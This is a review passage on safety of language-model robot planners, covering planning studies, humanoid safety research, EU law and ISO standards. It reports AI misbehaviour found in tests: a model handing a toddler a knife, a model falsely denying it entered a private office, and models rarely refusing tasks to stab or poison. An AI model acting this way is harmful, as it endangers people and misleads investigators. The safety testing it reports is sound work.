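Over ten simulated days, PPO alone earned an average reward of 221.4, counting both comfort and electricity cost. With GPT-4.1 choosing, the average was 5.1% higher, at 232.7. With two small models choosing, it was lower than with PPO alone, at 208.4 for Mistral-7B and 204.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. All three language models are old.

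Demirel and colleagues didn't compare the language model with the obvious simple rule of taking the proposal with the highest listed reward. The simulator supplied those rewards, and a real house would need its own model to predict them. GPT-4.1 cost about $0.55 a day, or $200 a year, and the paper doesn't convert the better reward into money, so it is unclear whether the system would pay for itself. The test covered a single building model.

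Mistakes are more dangerous in a power plant. *A Hierarchical LLM-Based Framework for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Orchestration* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026, at the South Korean institutes ETRI and GIST) describes a language model that directs three robots: a two-armed one for electrical panels, a vehicle, and an arm that fetches tools from drawers. The model receives a structured map that lists the rooms, equipment and connections, and which kind of robot each job requires. The two-armed robot learned its skills from human demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. Whatever the plan, separate monitors stop the vehicle if an obstacle comes too close and limit the force in the arms.

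The best model, GPT-OSS with 20 billion parameters, planned 55 of 60 orders correctly with the structured map and 51 with the same facts in ordinary prose. On the 15 hardest orders, which required working out missing steps, it got 11 right with the map and eight with prose. Across this model and a Qwen model, the map reduced the number of plans with invented tools, places or robots only from seven to five out of 120. The paper calls the rules in the map a hard constraint, but they are part of the model's prompt, and four of the 120 plans still broke an operating rule or repeated steps pointlessly.

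Lee and colleagues report results for each part separately. The two-armed robot opened the panel door in all 20 attempts, measured the voltage in 18 and switched off the power in 16. Suppose a difficult order requires the robots to fetch a voltage tester, drive to the panel and take a reading. If the parts fail independently, the chance of success is

0.733 × 0.92 × 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 0.59

where the factors stand for planning, opening the drawer, driving and measuring.

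Most of the failed voltage measurements happened because the probes narrowly missed their contacts. In a live plant, this failure could go unnoticed, because a probe that touches nothing may show zero volts, just as it would on a dead circuit. Electricians guard against this by checking the tester on a live source first, and the planner would also need a rule for it. The team tested the robots on a full-size panel in an ordinary building, because safety rules prohibit such experiments in working plants. The team also warns that a wrong map leads to plans that look valid but fail, for example when a tool is missing from its drawer.

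### Robots near people

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies on humanoid safety from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concern physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Fewer cover cybersecurity, standards or social effects.

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, cite a projection that humanoid robot shipments will rise from roughly 2,500 in 2024 to about 82,000 in 2026. They point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right still makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of these would be harmless, but in a hospital one could be deadly.

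Recent tests suggest that a planner that behaves well in conversation doesn't reliably do so when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested five current Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they only read about the situations, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in them. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had, so an accident investigator couldn't rely on its account. The team designed the situations to provoke failures, so the figures don't estimate how often such failures would happen in a home.

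Refusals are also rare when the request itself is dangerous. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a test that the group Robocurve ran with real two-armed robots. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a robot model called MolmoAct2 received five hazardous tasks across 300 trials. The models explicitly refused 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on a single task. If each model attempted each task equally often, the other 280 trials produced only two refusals.

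Some makers address the danger through the robot's posture instead. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a humanoid built by Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes near. This probably reduces the risk of the robot falling on someone, if it detects them.

A safety manoeuvre can cause harm, as an accident in San Francisco showed in October 2023. A driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi had no language-model planner, but one given a wrong state report could make the same kind of mistake.

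### What the law requires, and when

The European Union laws that matter most for these systems are the Machinery Regulation, which covers robots sold as machines, and the AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These duties include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and a declared level of accuracy.

| Rule | Example | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | A service robot | 20 January 2027 |
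| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | AI that manages critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems inside products | An insulin pump | 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act's duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The law firm Cooley notes that the amendment took effect on 27 July. Leaseurope, a trade federation, gives both new dates.

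The amendment also changed how the AI Act treats robots. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the act no longer applies directly to products under the Machinery Regulation. Instead, the European Commission can add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI through that regulation. The AI Act leaves cars largely to their own approval rules.

The Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230) sets special requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", its term for systems that learn. Such a machine must stay within a defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Software that performs a safety function must allow its safety-related decisions to be recorded. Where relevant, the machine must also show its operators what it is going to do and why. An independent body must assess safety components that rely on machine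 learning. Whether a language model counts as self-evolving after training is debatable.

### Standards for robots that can fall

ISO standards are voluntary, but manufacturers often use them to show that they comply with the law. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. According to the website Humanoid Liability, it assumes that a robot stays upright when it loses power, so it doesn't fit a humanoid that needs power to balance. A planned standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so it should be ready around mid-2028. Novanta supplies robot parts and belongs to the working group. The group covers industrial robots, while robots in homes come under another standard, ISO 13482, whose revision was in final approval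 in May 2026.

Besides the gap on falling, a study group of the engineering association IEEE (2025) found that existing standards don't fully cover the social and psychological side of contact between humanoids and people.

### Demands that a language-model planner finds hard to meet

The hardest demand is proof of reliability. Engineers often design a robot's safety functions, such as its emergency stop, to "performance level d" of the standard ISO 13849-1, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this through testing alone, one robot would have to run for more than 340 years without a failure. The best planner in the power-plant study got five of 60 orders wrong. A manufacturer can avoid having to prove that the planner is this reliable by keeping it out of every safety function and certifying only the monitor and the brakes.

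A menu of approved skills keeps a robot within fixed limits, but it doesn't define the task in advance, because much of a planner's value comes from handling requests that nobody listed. *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* (Hsu, 2026) points out that existing safety rules assume machines that behave predictably in controlled places. But a planner may respond differently to a small change in wording, as the driving system did with its longer prompt.

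A planner can easily meet the duty to communicate what the robot will do, because it can state its next step in plain language. Its log also makes record-keeping simple. Communicating why the robot will do it is harder, because the reason the planner gives may be false and the regulation doesn't specify how to check it.

Home robots must also meet demands that are hard to express as limits on distance or force. A certified brake, for example, would not have stopped the simulated robot from bringing the toddler a knife. In an interview published by the Robotics Center (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a policy researcher at ETRI, argues that the core problem for home robots goes beyond avoiding collisions and detecting people, and that ISO 13482 helps define acceptable behaviour.
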